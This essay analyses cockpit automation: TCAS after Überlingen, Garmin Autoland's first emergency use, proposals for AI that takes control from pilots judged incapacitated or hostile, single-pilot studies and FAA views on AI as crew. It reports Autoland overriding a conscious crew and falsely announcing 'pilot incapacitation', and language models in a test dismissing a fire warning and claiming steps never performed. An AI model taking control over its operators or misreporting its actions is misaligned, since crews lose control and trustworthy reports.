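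On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the contradiction, but the captain followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. The 757's pilots followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people.

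Either instruction to the Tupolev could have worked if everyone had followed the same source. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered, and German investigators found that the international rules and the operators' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The copilot spoke up, as crew resource management requires, but the crew had no clear rule for choosing between the instructions in the half-minute they had left.

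Since ICAO amended its procedures in 2003, a pilot must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

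The rule gives TCAS priority over the controller, but the pilot still carries out the TCAS instruction and can refuse it, for example to avoid a stall. TCAS is the better choice because it has coordinated the two aircraft's manoeuvres, while a controller may be working from an older radar picture.

Airbus has since let the autopilot fly the advisory, starting with the A380 in 2009. The pilot gets a traffic warning first and can take over by disconnecting the autopilot. Flying the advisory automatically removes the delay while a startled pilot reacts, and the risk that the pilot pulls in the wrong direction. There appears to be no public count of its use comparable to the Air Force's count of saves. It would not have made the rule unnecessary at Überlingen, because a captain who believed the controller could still have disconnected the autopilot and descended.

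### Losing cabin pressure

Pilots who lose cabin pressure at high altitude have little time before lack of oxygen affects their judgement, and they may not notice the change. In October 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart flew on for nearly four hours with its pilots unresponsive, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six aboard. In 2023, a Cessna Citation crash in Virginia killed four people, and the NTSB concluded that loss of pressure had probably incapacitated the pilot, according to AVweb's *Hypoxia Likely Cause Of Deadly Cessna Citation Crash*.

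Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics for smaller aircraft, sells an emergency descent mode that activates when the cabin loses pressure. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), the autopilot by default turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet, though aircraft manufacturers can change these settings. A pilot can deactivate the mode. The Airbus A350 also has an automatic descent function.

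The case for automatic descent is strong because a sensor can measure cabin pressure directly. A false reading would cause an unplanned descent, which could bring the aircraft close to other traffic or mountains, but a conscious pilot can stop the descent. Little public information is available about how often these systems have activated in service.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland continues from there to the runway. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it can also start automatically after erratic flying or an emergency descent if the pilot doesn't respond to its check. Long inactivity can also trigger it. On the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, a message appears when nobody has touched a Garmin control for 20 minutes, according to King Air Magazine (2023). After another minute, the message turns amber and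 a chime sounds. If nobody reacts within 30 more seconds, it turns red, the chime sounds again and Autoland begins.

The system broadcasts a distress call and, unless terrain is close, flies straight for 25 seconds to give controllers time to move other aircraft. It then chooses an airport by weather, wind and runway length, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and may shut down the engines. Pressing the autopilot disconnect button cancels it at any time. If someone presses the button by accident, the screen shows passengers how to start the system again, according to Garmin.

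Unlike a pilot, Autoland does not follow controllers' instructions, avoid other aircraft, or abandon the landing if something is blocking the runway. It also does not respond to TCAS, so the rule adopted after Überlingen does not help when one of the two aircraft is flying on Autoland. If the other aircraft's TCAS has issued an instruction that depends on the Autoland aircraft climbing, it may have to reverse that instruction at the last moment.

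By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. That flight ended safely, but both pilots were conscious.

### The first emergency use

On December 20, 2025, a King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement included in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) that the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland then engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that Garmin called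 it the first use of Autoland from start to finish in an actual emergency.

Autoland repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, which the operator says was false. Its chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Garmin's emergency systems were also "all-or-nothing". The pilots monitored Autoland and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

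The operator attributes both the descent and the Autoland activation to the loss of cabin pressure. Pressure loss triggers the descent, but Autoland should follow only if the pilots don't respond. Perhaps they were content with the descent and touched nothing, in which case the system could not have distinguished them from unconscious pilots. This is a guess, since the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reported on the flight, and the FAA was still investigating.

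The crew's reasons for leaving Autoland on are understandable, but the flight manual limits its use to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". Airliners that land automatically in fog carry two or three copies of critical equipment, so that a single failure does not stop the landing. Garmin persuaded regulators to relax some of these standards because an aircraft whose only pilot is unconscious will probably crash without Autoland, so even a fairly unreliable system is a great improvement. When two capable pilots are on board, Autoland has to be compared with them instead, and neither Garmin nor the FAA had certified it on that basis. In the pilots' defence, US rules let a pilot in command break any rule to the extent an emergency requires.

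Autoland also disrupted the crew's communication. One pilot was heard saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the radio explained that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The tower treated the aircraft as having no radio and told another pilot that the airport was closed. Autoland had taken over a task that the crew could still do and had given everyone else a false report about them.

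Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, said the designers made Autoland all-or-nothing because they worried about frantic passengers interfering with the controls. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aircraft certification and autonomy, argues that automating every task in a function is generally safer because it leaves fewer chances for miscommunication between people and machines. That makes sense when no pilot is available. To accommodate a conscious crew, Autoland could ask whether a pilot is present and, if one answers, keep flying but return control of the radio. It should also stop announcing that the pilots are incapacitated.

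### Germanwings 9525

On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit for a break. The copilot locked him out and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. For about ten minutes the autopilot flew the aircraft down towards the French Alps, while the copilot ignored calls from controllers and the captain tried to break down the door. All 150 people on board died.

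In their proposal for automated teammates, Shively and colleagues suggest that if a pilot deviates significantly from the flight plan "without a plausible explanation", the machine could contact controllers or the airline and, in extreme cases, take control. This could address a threat like the one on the Germanwings flight, where one pilot was alone at the controls, the target altitude was below the mountains, nobody answered the radio, and there were ten minutes to act.

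But pilots with honest reasons can behave in much the same way. A crew that has lost cabin pressure may descend before getting permission and wait to use the radio until their masks are on. A crew with smoke in the cockpit may be too busy to explain anything. US Airways 1549 left its route and descended towards a river. If a machine had taken control and tried to reach a runway, it might have killed everyone on board.

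A hostile pilot could give a plausible explanation by falsely reporting a loss of pressure. Asking controllers to confirm the takeover would help, but it would require a link that lets someone on the ground take control from the crew, and attackers would try to break into it. They could also falsify the aircraft's GPS position so that an obedient pilot appears to have left the route. Security measures can also be turned against the crew. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after September 11, 2001, to keep attackers out, and the Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out the captain.

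The override is the hardest part of the proposal to design. If the pilot can cancel the takeover, the Germanwings copilot could have cancelled it too. If the pilot can't, a crew facing a false activation could be as helpless as the Qantas 72 captain was at first. Requiring two people to cancel would stop a lone hostile pilot, but it would also stop an honest one whose colleague was unconscious or locked out.

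A ground-avoidance system would need less guesswork, because it only has to establish that the aircraft is about to hit a mountain. NLR's document recommends seriously considering Auto GCAS for wider use, but notes that someone must first identify where it might interfere with normal airline flying. On the Germanwings flight, such a system could have flown the aircraft over the first ridge whatever the copilot intended. He could then have tried again or looked for the off switch, so the system might only have given the captain more time to get through the cockpit door.

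### The conditions for a takeover

The argument for acting can be put as a comparison of expected harms. Let p be the probability, once the trigger has gone off, that the pilot really cannot or will not prevent a crash. Let B be the harm that a takeover would then avoid, and C the harm it does if the pilot was in fact coping. Taking over is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as p > C / (B + C). If a needless takeover does a hundredth as much harm as a crash, p has to exceed about 1%. If it does half as much harm, p has to exceed a third.

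The probability p that an alarm reflects a real emergency depends partly on how reliable the trigger is. A direct measurement, such as cabin pressure, usually gives a higher p than an inference about a person's condition. p also depends on how common the emergency is. When real cases are very rare, most alarms are false, even with a good detector.

C is the **harm from a false activation**, including later effects. A fighter pilot loses a few seconds to a needless pull-up, but after several such pull-ups, the pilot may switch the system off before a flight on which it is needed.

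**Time available** determines whether the machine can check that it needs to intervene before it acts. Auto GCAS can't question the pilot and still avoid the ground, so it has to act alone. In cruise, Autoland can usually wait for an answer. A machine that has several minutes should ask the pilot before taking over, because asking is its best chance to avoid a mistake.

**Ability to cancel** reduces C if the pilot knows how to cancel and can do it in time. It also reduces B if the wrong person cancels, such as a disoriented fighter pilot or a hostile airline pilot.

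The table applies these conditions to the systems in service and to two that an AI might make possible.

| System | Time available | What triggers it | Cost of a needless takeover | Effect of cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | A few seconds at most | Predicted path and a terrain map | A spoiled manoeuvre, and pilots who switch it off | A mistaken override can cause the crash |
| TCAS flown by the autopilot | About 15 to 35 seconds | Signals from the other aircraft | A short climb or descent | The pilot must then fly the advisory |
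| Emergency descent | Often less than a minute of clear thinking | Cabin pressure | An unplanned descent | A conscious pilot regains control |
| Autoland | Usually minutes | A button, erratic flying or no response | Landing with a less reliable system, a closed airport, a restricted radio | A conscious pilot regains control |
| AI that infers incapacitation | Minutes in cruise, seconds near the ground | Signs such as gaze, heart rate and missed tasks | Much the same as Autoland, but worse near the ground | A fit pilot regains control |
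| AI that infers intent | Sometimes minutes | A judgement about the pilot's reasons | The crew lose control during a real emergency | A hostile pilot regains control too |

### Inferring incapacitation or intent

Shively and colleagues also propose monitoring heart rate, blood pressure and gaze to detect an incapacitated pilot. An AI could combine these signs and detect a problem sooner than a 20-minute timer. But the signs are only indirect evidence of incapacitation, and sensor errors like those of the eye tracker in the FOCUS trial would be much more serious in a system that can take over the aircraft.

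Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated, with nobody else to fly the plane, on one flight in a million. The AI detects every such case but also raises a false alarm on one flight in 10,000. If it took over at every alarm, it would do so 101 times in a million flights, and 100 of those takeovers would be mistakes. If it first asked the pilot to press a button, and 99 out of 100 fit pilots did so in time, there would be only one mistaken takeover for each real one, a far larger improvement than most refinements of the model could achieve.

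The question works less well for a pilot who is awake but confused. A pilot short of oxygen, for example, may press a button out of habit. The system could require an answer that takes thought, such as the next assigned altitude, but a fit pilot dealing with a fire might then fail to answer. In a small aircraft with one pilot, it still seems reasonable to let an AI start Autoland in cruise if the question goes unanswered, as long as the pilot can cancel it with one press. On approach there may be no time for a question, so the AI would need much stronger evidence before taking over.

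An AI that infers intent can't use this method, because a hostile pilot can answer too. Deliberate crashes are also much rarer than medical emergencies. If one happened every 50 million flights, the same false alarm rate would produce 5,000 mistaken takeovers for each real case. Developers would also have too few real cases to train a model or test it properly.

The milder steps in Shively and colleagues' proposal are easier to defend. Contacting a controller about an unexplained descent does little harm if the pilot has a good reason, so an AI could do it on fairly weak evidence. Taking control would require the AI to decide whether the pilot's explanation is plausible, and language models have not been shown to be reliable enough for that. If a model with authority over the flight path dismissed a real fire warning, as one did in Yuan and colleagues' test, it could judge the crew's emergency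 descent unexplained and stop them from landing.

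## Can an AI stand in for the second pilot?

Airliners on long ocean routes in the 1940s usually had five people in the cockpit, and machines have since taken over three of their jobs. The radio operator, who exchanged messages with the ground in Morse code, left once voice radio was good enough for pilots to use themselves. In the 1960s and 1970s, equipment that tracked the aircraft's own movement replaced the navigator, who had worked out its position from the stars and radio beacons. The flight engineer, who ran the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel, was the last to go. By the early 1980s, computers could manage much of that work and show the pilots faults and the steps for dealing with them. American pilots' unions wanted to keep a third crew member, but a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that the new jets could fly safely without one.

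The jobs cut from the cockpit mostly produced something a machine could also produce, such as a position or a fuel figure. Accident rates kept falling, so supporters of smaller crews can say the earlier fears were wrong. But the flight engineer was also an extra person who might notice a mistake, and on United 173 the engineer was one of the two people who mentioned the fuel. When the engineers left, two pilots remained to check each other. Removing one of them would leave nobody to check the other.

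Two proposals would have an AI stand in for the second pilot. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would be alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), a large airliner would have only one pilot from take-off to landing.

### The case for one pilot in cruise

On flights too long for two pilots, airlines carry one or two more so that the pilots can take turns sleeping. Manufacturers argue that modern aircraft are automated enough for one pilot to manage the cruise, so two pilots could take turns sleeping without extra crew. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the aim of these extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) as reducing the number of pilots on long-haul flights. The manufacturers also say eMCOs would relieve fatigue, because each pilot would get a proper rest.

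The best argument from supporters of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) is that pilots already fly alone at times. European guidance lets one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, a practice called controlled rest. Under eMCO, the rest would last two to two and a half hours and the sleeping pilot would be out of the cockpit. This would be a large extension of current practice, but not a completely new kind of risk.

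*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes the design aims that Airbus listed in a 2022 presentation. The aircraft should cope with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reduce workload, give more help with failures, make errors less likely, and allow the pilot to take a toilet break safely. The manufacturers did not tell the researchers how they would achieve these aims.

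The savings for airlines are also unclear. In their final report, Rutten and colleagues assume that the limits on pilots' working hours will stay the same, so they expect no economic benefit. Airlines would benefit if regulators let two pilots work longer flights because each can sleep on the way. But a flight might then depend on both pilots getting their planned rest, and waking one early could force the aircraft to land short of its destination.

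### The case against

Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, describes the objections of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which calls itself the world's largest pilots' union. ALPA has campaigned against smaller crews since June 2023, together with the European Cockpit Association and the international federation of pilots' unions. They argue that software cannot replace the safety provided by two pilots who cross-check each other and decide together. ALPA responds to the fatigue argument by saying that countries with tired pilots should improve their rest rules.

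That answer is reasonable, but it does not show that one pilot in cruise would be unsafe. The unions also want to protect jobs, and the manufacturers want to sell aircraft. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. The unions want evidence that a smaller crew is as safe before anyone tries it. EASA has set the same standard, so it needed a study of what happens when one pilot is away.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

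*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the main trial of emergencies in a study that NLR led for EASA with European Union funding. In September 2024, nine two-pilot crews each flew a medical emergency and a double hydraulic failure in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain rested in a briefing room or at the coffee bar while the other pilot flew alone.

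The pilot flying could press a button to call the captain back, and the captain returned two or three minutes later. But for 15 minutes after the call, the captain could only watch and be briefed, not operate anything or take part in decisions. This restriction simulated sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

In the medical emergency scenario, the aircraft was passing Lisbon on its way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew reported that a passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then recovering. After 35 minutes, a doctor on board asked for a landing as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the wind at Lisbon rose until the airport closed.

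The pilots had no rule for when to wake the captain in this situation. Four of the nine called the captain after the first or second report, mainly because they expected more work later. The other five waited for the last report, so they had to plan a diversion just as the 15 minutes began. Several pilots said in real life they would hesitate to wake a captain for what might turn out to be nothing.

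The hydraulic failure was more clear-cut. The aircraft was starting across the North Atlantic towards San Francisco when one of its two hydraulic systems overheated. The crews had agreed to end the rest period at the first alert of this kind, and all nine pilots did so. As the captain sat down, the second system began to lose fluid. The aircraft then had to rely on electrical backups and needed a much longer runway.

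The pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. The median rose from 3.0 while they were alone to 4.0 after the captain returned to duty in the medical emergency, but fell from 7.9 to 6.8 in the hydraulic failure. Ratings varied widely in the hydraulic failure, with two pilots giving 10 and two giving 0 while they were alone. All nine carried out the checklist steps for the failed system correctly, but they had a working autopilot throughout, and several said the same failure would have been much harder in an older Airbus.

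One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic fault, a mistake he later blamed on his workload. A second alarm alerted him, and he switched the autopilot back on. The alarm gave him the warning that would have been expected from a monitoring pilot, although he could have missed it among the other alarms.

### The closed airport

In the medical emergency, one pilot flying chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. The captain, who had just come back, also asked for a course to Lisbon. They discovered the mistake later and diverted to Faro, which delayed them by only a few minutes.

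The two reports differ on how the crew discovered the error. According to the conclusion of the simulator report by Rutten and colleagues, the pilot flying noticed it himself while explaining his decision to the captain. According to the final report, the crew corrected it when both pilots worked through FORDEC together. If the first version is right, the pilot flying may only have needed someone to explain his decision to. The researchers suggest that a lone pilot talk a problem through aloud, as programmers do with a rubber duck. An AI that asked for an explanation might do at least as well. If the second version is right, the captain's own contribution mattered, and an AI would have to ask good questions.

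In another crew that made the same mistake with Lisbon, the returning captain chose it first and missed the notice. Yet in both emergencies, the returning captains tended to rate their own situational awareness higher than the pilots who had been flying all along rated theirs. These self-ratings are poor evidence, since pilots cannot take account of a notice they don't know they have missed.

### Fifteen minutes of waiting

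Five of the nine captains broke the rule to stay passive for 15 minutes in the medical emergency, and six broke it in the hydraulic failure, mostly by calculating landing distances, entering data or joining in the decision. This is hardly surprising, since captains are responsible for the flight. Because they helped, the workload ratings probably understate how hard it would be for a pilot to get through those 15 minutes without help.

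The rule was also hard on the pilots flying, who had to choose an airport alone or lose time. One of them kept flying towards Iceland until his captain could take part, taking the aircraft further from the airports in Britain while a red message to land as soon as possible was showing. "The diversion decision is not a SFO decision," said one senior first officer, who also found 15 minutes a long time to wait.

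In eight of the 18 flights, the pilot flying chose a diversion airport before the captain was allowed to take part, and the crews later changed four of those choices. It is doubtful that the captains corrected a mistake each time. One change was from Lisbon to Faro, and two others were from Iceland or Scotland to London, which was about an hour further away.

The London diversions came from how three crews calculated their landing distance in the hydraulic failure. They left out reverse thrust, which uses the engines to help slow the aircraft on the runway, although the failure had not affected it. This raised the calculated distance to more than 3,400 metres, which ruled out every nearby airport. The report's text says all three crews headed for London, but its table of final decisions lists only two.

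Nobody could establish whether these crews forgot reverse thrust or left it out deliberately as a safety margin. If they forgot, the pilots failed to cross-check after the captain had returned to the cockpit. The researchers noticed that crews did not always use a structured routine such as FORDEC once both pilots were on duty.

### What a lone pilot lacks

The trial was part of a larger study that also included a second simulator trial, a survey and reviews of earlier research. In the final report, Rutten and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots. They give three main reasons.

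In a 1971 experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated. The researchers treat this as the standard for a machine, and found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Eye trackers can measure drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may stop them from working. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may touch no controls for a long time in cruise. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, which would help with drowsiness but might be too late for a stroke, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

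Drowsiness is the more common problem. In the second trial, which used an A320 simulator, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, and people are bad at judging when it has worn off. The A320 trial found no effect of interrupted rest on how crews handled an engine fire, but it had few participants, and crews did say they found it difficult to work as a team again. The hardest case may be a sudden loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet a person can think clearly for roughly 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask.

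The study found no technology or procedure that could make up for the loss of the second pilot's cross-checks. Software could check some predictable tasks, but a lone pilot would have to check their own work on the rest, and a person who has misunderstood something will probably misunderstand it again when checking.

The report also identifies toilet breaks as an obstacle. Healthy people go to the toilet about every two hours on average, and the proposed rest periods last up to two and a half hours. A pilot who could not wait would leave the controls to a colleague who had just woken up.

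### Nine crews and no AI

Nine crews are far too few to say how often these errors would happen, and the researchers make no statistical claim. The captains had not slept, and everyone knew that something would interrupt the rest period. Only three of the nine pairs worked for the same airline. No crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots present from the start, so the trial can't show that a pilot's absence caused the errors.

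The study also did not include an AI assistant. The A350 had its ordinary warnings and autopilot, and the manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they plan to add. The results therefore show what pilots lose when one of them leaves today's cockpit, but not how much of that a future AI could supply. Failing to show that two arrangements are equally safe also does not prove that one is more dangerous.

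NASA had already made the comparison that the A350 trial lacked. For *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (2017), Randall Bailey and colleagues worked with the FAA to test airline pilots in a full-motion airliner simulator. The pilots flew in normal crews of two, in crews with one pilot resting until called, and alone, both on normal flights and during system failures. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than crews of two, and rated both safety and their own performance as significantly worse. But every crew, including the pilots flying alone, overcame every failure.

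Defenders of single-pilot flying can argue from this result that one pilot coped each time, even without new equipment. Critics can argue that the pilots had less spare capacity, and that airline accidents are so rare that a simulator trial would almost certainly miss a doubling of the rate. The critics have the stronger argument about safety, because almost any reasonable arrangement will succeed in a few dozen flights. Like the A350 trial, the NASA study used existing cockpits, so it also leaves open whether AI can stand in for the second pilot.

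### Qantas 32

In these trials, the aircraft could recognise each failure and had a checklist for it. On November 4, 2010, the crew of Qantas Flight 32 faced a failure the designers had not planned for, when a turbine disc burst in one of the Airbus A380's four engines shortly after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic lines in the wing. The screens filled with dozens of fault messages, each with its own procedure. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them.

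The crew did not follow all the messages. Some called for transferring fuel between tanks, but the crew doubted that the fuel system was intact and decided against it. One of the pilots went into the cabin to look at the damage. There, a pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out that the tail-camera view on the seat-back screens seemed to show a leak.

The software for calculating landing distance also gave no result at first. The crew knew that the runway in Singapore was dry, so they removed the inputs that applied only to a wet one, and the software then showed that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. After landing, one engine would not shut down and fuel was leaking near hot brakes. The crew judged that sending people down the slides was more dangerous than keeping them on board until firefighters had made the area safe. None of the 469 people on board was hurt.

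The crew supplied information that the aircraft's sensors lacked, and they judged which instructions still made sense for a damaged aircraft. However, five pilots were in the cockpit, because two senior captains were on board to carry out checks. The flight is good evidence for the value of human judgement, but it doesn't show that two pilots would have managed as well, or that one would have failed.

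The case is also a weaker argument against AI than it may seem, because an AI could have sorted the messages by importance in seconds and watched the tail camera from the start. A language model might well have suggested removing the wet-runway inputs. But the crew succeeded partly by departing from procedures, and language models often failed in the *AeroCopilotBench* test by doing the same. An AI in the second seat would have to distinguish a procedure that no longer fits the aircraft from one that merely looks unnecessary, and nobody has shown that an AI can do this reliably.

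### What an AI would have to supply

Conventional software could catch the errors in the A350 trial. It could check the chosen airport against the latest notices and warn that Lisbon was closed. The landing calculator could prompt the crew to confirm that they meant to leave out reverse thrust. Pilots in the trial asked for a similar system that would weigh the weather and landing distance at each airport and give a lone pilot a second opinion. But in the earlier diversion trial, most of the pilots who received only recommendations followed a bad one, and a tired pilot with no colleague may be even less likely to question it.

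Designers can easily write a check for an error that has already happened, but a second pilot also catches errors that nobody has thought of. Suppose that pilots make 1,000 errors, 950 of kinds the designers foresaw and 50 of kinds they did not. A human colleague who catches 80% of each group would miss 200. Software that catches 99% of the foreseen errors and none of the others would miss only about 60, but flights would be less safe with the software than with the human colleague if most of the dangerous errors were among the 50. A trained model might catch some of the unforeseen errors because it does not depend on a list of known errors, but its makers would have to test it on errors that they did not choose themselves.

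Eliminating the second pilot altogether would require much more. In the report on single-pilot flights, Rutten and colleagues discuss four possible arrangements:

- **No change to the aircraft.** Airlines would fly large aircraft with one pilot as operators already fly some small jets. The researchers reject this because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft.
- **A backup person on board**, such as a flight attendant with pilot training. The airline would have to carry this person on every flight and keep his or her skills up to date.
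- **Automation** in place of the second pilot.
- **A pilot on the ground**, who would either help several flights when needed or stay with one throughout. A ground pilot for every flight would save nothing, and any such arrangement depends on a radio link that has to be reliable and secure.

Incapacitation is also a problem for the automated version. In cruise under eMCO, the aircraft only has to hold steady until the resting pilot arrives, but in single-pilot operations there is no other pilot on board. If the pilot collapses during take-off, the aircraft has to detect it almost instantly and either stop or continue by itself. If it continues, it also has to choose an airport and land. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would need to be able to fly almost entirely without a pilot.

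So an AI for this purpose would have to stand in for both pilots, at least for a time. Garmin's Autoland already does part of this in small aircraft. The remaining pilot would mostly watch, and would make the decisions that nobody had foreseen. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people do this kind of job badly.

Incapacitation also provides the clearest evidence that a second pilot saves lives. American accident data for 1980 to 1989, cited in the same report, include 32 cases of incapacitation on charter and similar flights, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. In 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter aircraft of the 1980s had none of today's emergency systems, so an automated aircraft should do better than they did, but to stand in for the second pilot it would have to match the airlines' record of landing safely in every case.

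Airlines could test the AI cautiously in a cockpit that still has two pilots, so that the second pilot would be there when the AI was wrong. They could record which errors it catches, which it misses and how often it raises a false alarm, and compare this with what the pilot monitoring notices. The results would replace guesses about cross-checking with figures, but they would not show how a pilot behaves when alone with the AI for two hours.

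### Where the proposals stand in 2026

EASA accepted the study's conclusion and has postponed exploring smaller crews, without ruling them out permanently. It says more research and new cockpit technology must come first. Its 2025 safety plan redirected the rulemaking task towards "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews, including tools to reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. EASA will consider new kinds of operation only if these tools prove beneficial in normal two-pilot flying.

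Airbus's plan has also slowed, at least by the unions' account. Jason Ambrosi, ALPA's president, said in late 2025 that there had been talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026, but that the push had since stalled. Francis adds that supporters of eMCO did not present a proposal at ICAO's latest assembly. ALPA credits its own campaign, but EASA's findings would have made such a proposal hard to defend anyway. In the United States, 190 members of the House and 35 senators have signed letters in favour of keeping two pilots.

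Since 1984, the FAA has granted exemptions that let suitably trained pilots fly alone in older Cessna Citations, business jets that are certified for two pilots. Under its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), published on September 28, the agency will grant no more exemptions and is withdrawing those that remain.

One reason was that many training providers had broken the exemptions' conditions. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records and falsified checks of pilots' skills. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* reports that 13 of the 14 exemption holders reviewed had lost their exemptions or been refused extensions. The other reason was that the Citations flown under exemptions had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as similar models.

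We can learn little from that figure about the value of a second pilot. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* explains that the FAA compared the exempted jets with Citations approved for single-pilot flight, so both groups were flying with one pilot. The difference could come from the design of the older aircraft, from poor training, or from how much each group flew, since the agency counted aircraft and not flight hours. Two industry groups have questioned the data, and none of the jets had an AI as a second pilot.

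The reasoning behind the exemptions is more relevant to airliners than the accident rate is. In 1984, the FAA answered safety concerns by saying that no data specifically showed that flying these jets alone was less safe, and that the exemption would help provide some. It took more than 40 years to conclude that the arrangement did not give an equivalent level of safety. For eMCO, EASA requires proponents to show that the operation is no less safe, which is a better rule for aircraft carrying hundreds of people.

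AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford is willing to consider proposals for a new way to allow single-pilot Citation flights, with extra training and aircraft modifications, though the policy has not changed. He said that any exemption would have to provide at least an equivalent level of safety. The FAA could judge this partly from decades of single-pilot Citation flights, but there is no such record for airliners with an AI in place of the second pilot.

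## Is the AI a crew member or a tool, and who answers for what it does?

American aviation law defines a crew member as "a person assigned to perform duty in an aircraft during flight time". An AI-based system is not a person, so it cannot take a crew member's place, however many of the duties it performs. Regulators and researchers still disagree about whether to design such a system, and train pilots to use it, as if it were a partner. NASA's researchers and EASA describe humans and AI as a team. The FAA rejects that language because it wants to be clear about who is responsible for a safe flight.

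### The two views

Supporters of teaming argue that a system which shares tasks has to coordinate with the people doing the rest, and that designers have to plan for this. On Asiana 214, none of the pilots registered that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed. A designer who had thought of this as one crew member handing over a duty might have required the pilots to acknowledge the change. Supporters do not claim that the machine is the pilot's equal. Shively and colleagues keep the pilot in command, and EASA holds people accountable throughout Level 2.

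In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA introduced "human-AI teaming" for systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. It argued that giving AI this much authority required design principles for how people and AI interact.

The FAA took the opposite view in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed on July 23, 2024. One of the roadmap's seven guiding principles is "Avoid Personification", which means treating AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The agency writes that AI can affect the crew's responsibilities but cannot be part of crew resource management, and that it "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions".

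The FAA's main reason is responsibility. The agency says that when automation takes over a task from people, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system's designer, who must state which responsibilities belong to people and which requirements belong to the system. People who talk about the AI as a colleague may start to treat it as something that can be responsible. In the FAA's view, AI may have some control authority over a flight function but "is not accountable for anything". The designer and the maintainer are accountable, unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else.

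Its other reason is that an AI fails differently from a person. Pilots know roughly how a tired or distracted colleague behaves, and calling a machine a "teammate" encourages them to expect the same of it. In Yuan and colleagues' test, for instance, language models sometimes reported completing steps they had never performed. The FAA wants pilots to understand that they are dealing with a system and not "another human with whom they can reason or negotiate".

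The FAA goes too far when it excludes AI from CRM. Its own definition of CRM covers the use of hardware and information as well as people, so an AI in the cockpit would be part of CRM in the same sense as an autopilot. The agency presumably means that AI cannot be a participant, which is consistent with its 2004 circular.

The roadmap is a plan that nobody has to comply with. The FAA calls it a living document, but no later version seems to have appeared. An advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency produce such a roadmap. The FAA placed it within a national framework for AI that included an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation does not undermine the argument about personification, which is based on how the FAA certifies aircraft.

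### Academic critics of the teammate idea

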